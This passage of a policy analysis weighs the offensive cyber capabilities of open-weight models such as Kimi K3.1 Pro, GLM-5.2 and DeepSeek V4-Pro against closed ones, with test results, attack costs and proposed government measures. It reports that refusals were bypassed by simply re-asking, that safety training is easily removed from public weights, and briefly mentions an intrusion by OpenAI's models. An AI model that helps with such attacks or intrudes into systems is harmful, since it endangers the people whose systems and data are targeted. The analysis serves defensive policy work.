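Each of these measures depends on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer watch how people use the model, ban a user or withdraw it. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

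Recent open models haven't required even that effort. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

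Re-testing an open model can still warn defenders, but it can't lead to a restriction on the model. The margin therefore has to cover everything people may add later, including fine-tuning. With the invented margin of 24 points a year and a threshold of 50 percent, Heron can score at most 44 percent if its maker runs the model itself and re-tests it every three months. If the maker publishes the weights and people use them for two years, the margin is 48 points and the limit falls to 2 percent, which is close to a ban on publishing.

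The calculation probably overstates the margin, because gains may slow and people may move to newer models before the two years are over. It also leaves out other open models. If they are already as capable as Heron, publishing Heron's weights adds little risk. But each new release could then be used to justify the next, so a rule-maker who accepts this argument should require the new model to be no better than the existing ones after fine-tuning and with good scaffolds.

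Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, shows how large the later gains can be. In October the company introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more post-training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 solved 33.3 percent of tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent.

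If 80 percent had been the danger level on that test, K3 would have needed a margin of 47 points to allow for three months of further training by its own maker. Few outsiders could match this training, because Moonshot used large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. A government could have prevented Moonshot's further training with a halt that covered post-training. But after July, K3's weights were available to anyone with the chips and skill to train it further.

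Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data to make the model less dangerous before release. The released model solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without these cuts. The difference is about a sixth of the total gain over K3. Outsiders can fine-tune the released model on similar material and might recover some of the lost points. Other developers can also make such cuts less effective by releasing models with stronger cyber capabilities. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test.

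### How far open models trail closed ones

Defenders need to know how long open models take to reach the level of the best closed ones. In its July study, AISI measured this lag by finding older closed models that performed about as well as two open models, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, and comparing the release dates.

AISI gave the models 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill. The easiest 18 were for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 were for experts with more than ten years of it. The models had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The same closed models were the closest matches when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million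 tokens, so the lower token limit doesn't explain the result.

On The Last Ones, the open models were further behind. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. Using both kinds of test, AISI estimates that open models are 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

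AISI did no special elicitation for the open models and says that its set-up probably understates their capabilities slightly. Their scores are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker could get from them, which matters more for a threshold than the gap between open and closed models. The gap isn't necessarily smaller than measured, because better scaffolds might help the closed models as well.

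Shortly after this study, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports these results, to which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the exact ExploitBench percentages:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
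|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target (41 tasks) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the best closed models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the tasks. The assessment was preliminary and used only one benchmark for exploit development, because the way K3 was hosted limited the tests the institutes could run.

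The Decoder suggests that K3's results were weak because Moonshot may have trained it on the output of an Anthropic model, as a White House adviser had alleged. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so K3 would have learned little about exploits from that output. If this is right, restrictions on closed models also slow the progress of open ones. But the explanation is speculative, and K3.1 Pro's later gains suggest that a developer can make up for missing examples with its own reinforcement learning.

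*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) compares models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports the models' scores. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top score of 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

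K3.1 Pro came too late for that comparison. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with a closed model from June on three new ranges. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes the ranges and results:

| Range | Defenses | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Basic precautions, such as antivirus on every machine | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Completed in 2 of 10 |
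| Doing Life Advanced | The same network, with security updates and fewer user privileges, attacked from outside | Completed in 1 of 10 | Never completed |
| Zero Energy | No known way in | Failed all 12 | Failed all 12 |

These numbers are too small to show which model is better. AISI didn't test exploit development, where K3 had been weakest. As in its other ranges, nobody was defending the networks. AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but left K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it, and K3.1 Pro refused nothing. K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

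The estimates use different models and tests, but they all put the gap between closed and open models at well under a year. A halt that covers only the leading closed developers would therefore have a limited effect. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open model could reach Astra's level between January and April 2027, even if Astra's developer trains no more models. AISI expects today's best closed abilities to reach open models during 2027. Open developers might progress more slowly without new closed models to learn from, but they would probably still catch up with the existing ones. To prevent this, the halt has to cover open developers, including their post-training.

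### What a lower price buys

Open models can be much cheaper to run, so an attacker can make up for some of their weakness by using more tokens. At AISI's prices, a run of 100 million tokens costs $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so $85 buys roughly 7.1 billion tokens from V4-Pro, about 71 times as many as from Opus 4.5.

Suppose a model succeeds in 10 percent of runs at 100 million tokens. If its success rate keeps rising by 18 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, a single run with 71 times as many tokens, or about 1.85 tenfold increases, would succeed about 43 percent of the time. If its success rate has already levelled off, the longer run would still succeed 10 percent of the time.

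The attacker could instead make 71 separate runs against a target that can be reset. A 1 percent chance of success per run gives a 51 percent chance of at least one success, but if the model lacks the skill for one of the steps, all 71 runs fail. A curve of success against *total* tokens, including repeated runs, covers both cases, and spending more money helps only while that curve is rising.

AISI's results suggest that V4-Pro's low price matters more for short tasks than for long attacks. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which had stopped improving there before 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether such stalls come from missing hacking skills or from trouble with long plans. If the trouble is with long plans, a better scaffold might let performance rise with more tokens again, and cheap tokens would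 then help with long attacks too.

On narrow tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, Opus cost about 45 times as much per task. That is less than the 71-fold difference in price per token, probably because V4-Pro used more tokens per task. An attacker with many easy targets could still use V4-Pro to attack about 45 of them for what one would cost with Opus. The more capable GLM-5.2 costs $46 per run, so an attacker would get less than twice as many tokens from it as from Opus for the same money. These are advertised prices, and AISI notes that its own costs may have differed because it ran the open models through other providers.

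By December, an attacker no longer had to accept a much weaker model. Faisal reports that a successful K3.1 Pro run on AISI's new ranges cost about $42. If failed runs cost about the same, each success cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on Doing Life Advanced, including the failed runs.

### What governments can still do

The gap between closed and open models gives defenders some time to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have open models of the same strength. These repairs protect against attacks that use any model, including those that nobody can recall. A halt that also holds back open developers would give defenders more time.

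Four to seven months may be too short to get flaws patched, though. If it takes three months to find a flaw and write the fix, and another two for most users to install it, the work fits into a gap of seven months but not one of four. The gap between two closed developers can be much shorter. Axios points out that GPT-5.5 followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos within weeks, so the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

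Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Open-source developers often publish a fix in the source code before the update reaches users, and someone who studies the change can work out what the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and fixes for the Firefox browser. The model produced working exploits for about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it succeeded against six versions of the browser, which has more than 200 million users. Governments should therefore use a halt to help software makers deliver updates faster, as well as find flaws.

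People also have to handle the repairs. They reported so many critical flaws in late October 2026 that some called the period "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) cites reports that emergency response teams were strained, but he takes the strain as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to fix the internet's software. He expects the number of reported flaws to take a long time to level off. If he is right, a halt of a few months would end while repairs were still under way.

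AISI's December results suggest that basic security precautions are worth having but may not stop current open models. The Doing Life network followed basic security guidance, and K3.1 Pro still got through it in 3 of 10 attempts. The model failed all 12 attempts at Zero Energy, although its true success rate there could be as high as about 22 percent. Stronger precautions may therefore work until open models reach the level of Astra, which did solve Zero Energy.

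Governments could also limit large-scale use through the companies that rent out computing. K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, more than 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each can hold, so most people who want to use the model will have to rent chips or pay a hosting company. Hosting companies could check customers' identities, watch for attacks and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does.

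After a halt, such rules could make it harder to run thousands of attacks at once or do the very long runs that keep a model improving. They could do little about a single $42 attack, which looks like any other small job. A company that rents out bare chips may not see what its customers run on them, and attackers can go to a country without such rules or use their own hardware. Smaller open models also need far fewer chips.

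Rules about releasing weights can be the most effective measure, but only for weights that are still private. A training halt alone doesn't stop a company from publishing a model it has already trained, so an agreement needs to cover publication separately. Compliance with publication rules would be easier to check than compliance with most other parts of a halt, because weights have to be public before many people can use them. The agreement could require developers to test a fine-tuned copy with the best scaffolds before release and to apply the margin to that result.

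It should also allow time for the tests. Moonshot planned to publish the weights 11 days after introducing K3 and 12 days after introducing K3.1 Pro. The joint assessment of K3 came out four days before the planned date but was preliminary. AISI published its K3.1 Pro results on 8 December, more than a month after the weights were due. A waiting period of two or three months would have given both institutes time to finish before the decision became permanent. Governments could also make developers wait until defenders have had equally strong closed models for, say, a year, which would roughly double the preparation time.

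Such rules would hinder defenders too. AISI notes that open models let people keep their data private and give them a tool that no provider can change or withdraw. Hugging Face used open-weight models to respond to the July intrusion by OpenAI's models. The rules would also need the governments of the main open developers to take part, especially China's, since K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and V4.1-Flash all come from Chinese companies. The rules would not affect copies of these models that people have already downloaded.
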